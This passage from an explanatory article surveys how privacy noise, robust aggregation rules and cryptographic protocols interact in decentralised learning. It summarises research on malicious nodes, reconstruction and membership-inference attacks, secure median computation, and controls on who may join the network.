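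Adding one random link between the groups nearly doubled γ, and He and colleagues recommend such links. A designer also has to check whether a new link lets a node see all of a neighbour's inputs. In the eight-dimensional hypercube, a random extra link forms a triangle only 11% of the time, and one triangle is not enough to expose a node with eight or nine neighbours.

### Why noise weakens robust aggregation

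Robust rules rely on honest messages being fairly close together, but privacy noise pushes them apart. Suppose two nodes hold the same million-parameter model and each adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. Their messages are then about 14 apart, so clipping has to allow at least that distance to leave honest messages intact. The noise is spread over a million directions and typically moves a message by about 0.01 in any one direction, whereas an attacker can make a change of 14 entirely in the direction that does the most harm.

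Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023), in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, derive the cost for decentralised SGD. Each node clips its gradients to a length of at most φ and adds noise with a standard deviation of C times the learning rate. After K rounds, apart from any error due to clipping gradients, their bounds scale as

privacy loss ∝ φ²K/C²

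training error ∝ (ρ² + χ²)(φ² + C²).

ρ measures how far a rule's result can be from a weighted average of the honest messages, relative to the spread of those messages. χ² measures how unequal the honest nodes' total weights are. Without malicious nodes, both can be zero, and the error caused by the noise fades as the learning rate shrinks. With malicious nodes, some error always remains, and more noise makes it larger. The full bound also multiplies the noise term by the number of parameters.

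They trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits with ten honest nodes, two malicious ones and a privacy budget of ε = 4.72. The last column of the table describes the two most damaging attacks they tried:

| Rule | Treatment of outliers | Bound on ρ² + χ² | Result with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values for each parameter | 2.06 | Failed |
| Clipping | Moves distant models closer | 2.77 | Failed |
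| Iterative outlier scissor | Repeatedly drops the model farthest from the average | 0.11 | Performed well |

More noise lowered both ε and accuracy. In a network of 100 nodes, each node had fewer examples, so any single example was harder to hide, and the same noise gave ε = 53, which guarantees little privacy.

Ye and colleagues also tested leakage directly. They surrounded a node with curious neighbours and had it compute every gradient on the same image of a zero. The neighbours reconstructed the image when the node used robust aggregation alone. They see all the inputs the node aggregates, so they can calculate the result of any fixed rule and subtract it, as they can with a plain average. When the node also added noise, they could not reconstruct the image.

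### How large the cost has to be

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, prove a lower limit on the error of any method that is both private and robust. In their setting, n participants with m examples each communicate only with a curious server, and f participants are malicious. For a model with d parameters, the error is at least of the order of

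d/(ε²nm²) + f/(nε²m²) + fG²/n,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where G measures how much the participants' data differ. The first term is the cost of privacy alone, and the last is the cost of robustness alone. The middle term is the extra cost of having both, which is f/d times the cost of privacy. With ten malicious participants and a million parameters, it adds only a thousandth of one per cent to that cost.

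Whether a system can get close to this limit depends on its aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues' rule, SMEA, averages the n − f messages whose maximum spread in any direction is smallest, which catches attackers who concentrate their influence in one direction. Their paper's bound on the extra error is d times larger for more common rules, such as taking the median of each parameter.

However, SMEA has to compare every group of n − f messages. With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, there are 17 trillion groups. A node with eight neighbours, two of them malicious, would have only 36 groups to check, so the rule might suit sparse graphs. But the proof covers a central server and does not show that SMEA would keep its advantage in a network where each node applies it separately.

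Combining defences can also have unexpected effects. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* studies a malicious participant in federated learning who sends false updates to slow training, because gradients from a poorly trained model are easier to invert. One attack cut the model's accuracy on handwritten digits from 81% to 48% and made reconstructed images more accurate. During the first 20 rounds, stronger noise also made reconstruction easier, probably because it slowed training too. A badly chosen defence could improve the reconstructed images by 10–15% compared with no defence.

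Leakage can help an attacker damage the model. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) considers malicious participants who run a membership test on an honest participant's gradients and use the result to decide how to behave. Adding noise makes that test less reliable, so it can hinder this attack even though it makes outliers harder to spot.

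### Checking messages without reading them

Cryptography can enforce limits on hidden values. With a range proof, for example, a node shows that a secret number lies in a permitted range without revealing it. This would stop a node from adding an enormous value to a secure sum, but it would not stop an echo, because an echoed model has ordinary values.

*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple form of this idea to find the median of each parameter. The protocol announces a threshold, and every node answers 1 if its value is at or below it and 0 otherwise. The protocol then lowers the threshold if more than half the answers are 1, raises it otherwise, and repeats until it has narrowed down the median. If five nodes hold 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 10, the search ends near 1.5.

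Each node splits its answer into secret shares and gives them to a small committee. The members can add up answers without learning any of them. To check that a hidden answer b is 0 or 1, they compute b(1 − b) and reveal only this product, which is zero only for valid answers. They replace invalid answers with 0. A malicious node can still lie, but this changes each count by at most one. Other committees combine the counts and add noise before anyone sees the total.

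This avoids several of the conflicts above. Nodes never see each other's models, and all of them receive the same result, so colluding nodes have no differing sums to subtract. The rule also doesn't favour a node's own model. It tolerates malicious nodes if they make up less than a quarter of the network.

Each node's communication grows only with a power of the logarithm of the network's size. Touat and colleagues simulated up to a million participants and report that the busiest node sent nearly a thousand times less data than its counterpart in the closest competing system.

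The privacy noise makes the protocol unsuitable for small networks, because it has to protect the count at every threshold for every parameter in every round. By the paper's formula, a run of 1,000 rounds with 100,000 parameters and eight thresholds per parameter needs noise with a standard deviation of about 20,000 in every count to meet a privacy budget of ε ≈ 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That is 2% of a million participants, but far larger than any count from six hospitals or even 256 nodes. Leaving out the noise would be risky, because an exact median can be one participant's value.

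Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing*, apply robust aggregation rules, such as the median, to encoded models. Participants mix random noise into their parameters and send a different encoded share to every other participant. Each participant applies the rule to the shares it holds, and a server combines the results into an approximate answer. In one test, a malicious participant added heavy random noise to its update. Accuracy after ten rounds was 97.6% with an encoded median, 98.5% with an ordinary median and 63.4% with a plain average.

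They also measured leakage using membership inference on CIFAR-10. The attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 62% of the time without protection and 50% of the time with encoding, no better than guessing. But the two tests were not equivalent. Without protection, the malicious server kept returning the victim's own model, much like an echo attack. Encoding prevents this, so the researchers attacked the shared model in that test. The result supports hiding individual models, but doesn't show how much the encoding would protect a model that had already memorised its owner's data.

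One method for detecting false results in "decentralised learning" applies to a different setting, in which one data owner sends encoded data to several workers. The owner decodes different subsets of their results and looks for disagreements. This works because all the workers compute on encodings of the same data. Neighbours in decentralised SGD train on different data, so disagreement between their models does not show that a neighbour is malicious.

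### Deciding who may connect

Robust rules and secure protocols both assume that malicious nodes are a minority, at least among a node's neighbours or committee members. An attacker who can join under many names can break that assumption, which He and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Possible solutions include blockchains and "proof of personhood", which aims to give each person only one identity. Signed messages can also prove who sent what, but each node then needs a unique identity known to all the others, and He and colleagues say that communication grows with the square of the network's size.

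Six hospitals could easily meet these requirements by agreeing on a list of members and links and having the hospitals at both ends sign each link. Before accepting a new neighbour, a hospital could check whether that neighbour would receive messages from all of the hospital's other neighbours. It could also cap the total weight it gives to newcomers, which would limit the influence of any that turn out to be malicious.

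The list would not reveal secret collusion or private links outside the network. Pasquini and colleagues point out that relying on trusted neighbours requires strong assumptions about people's behaviour and the security of their software. A trustworthy hospital becomes a malicious node if its computer is hacked.
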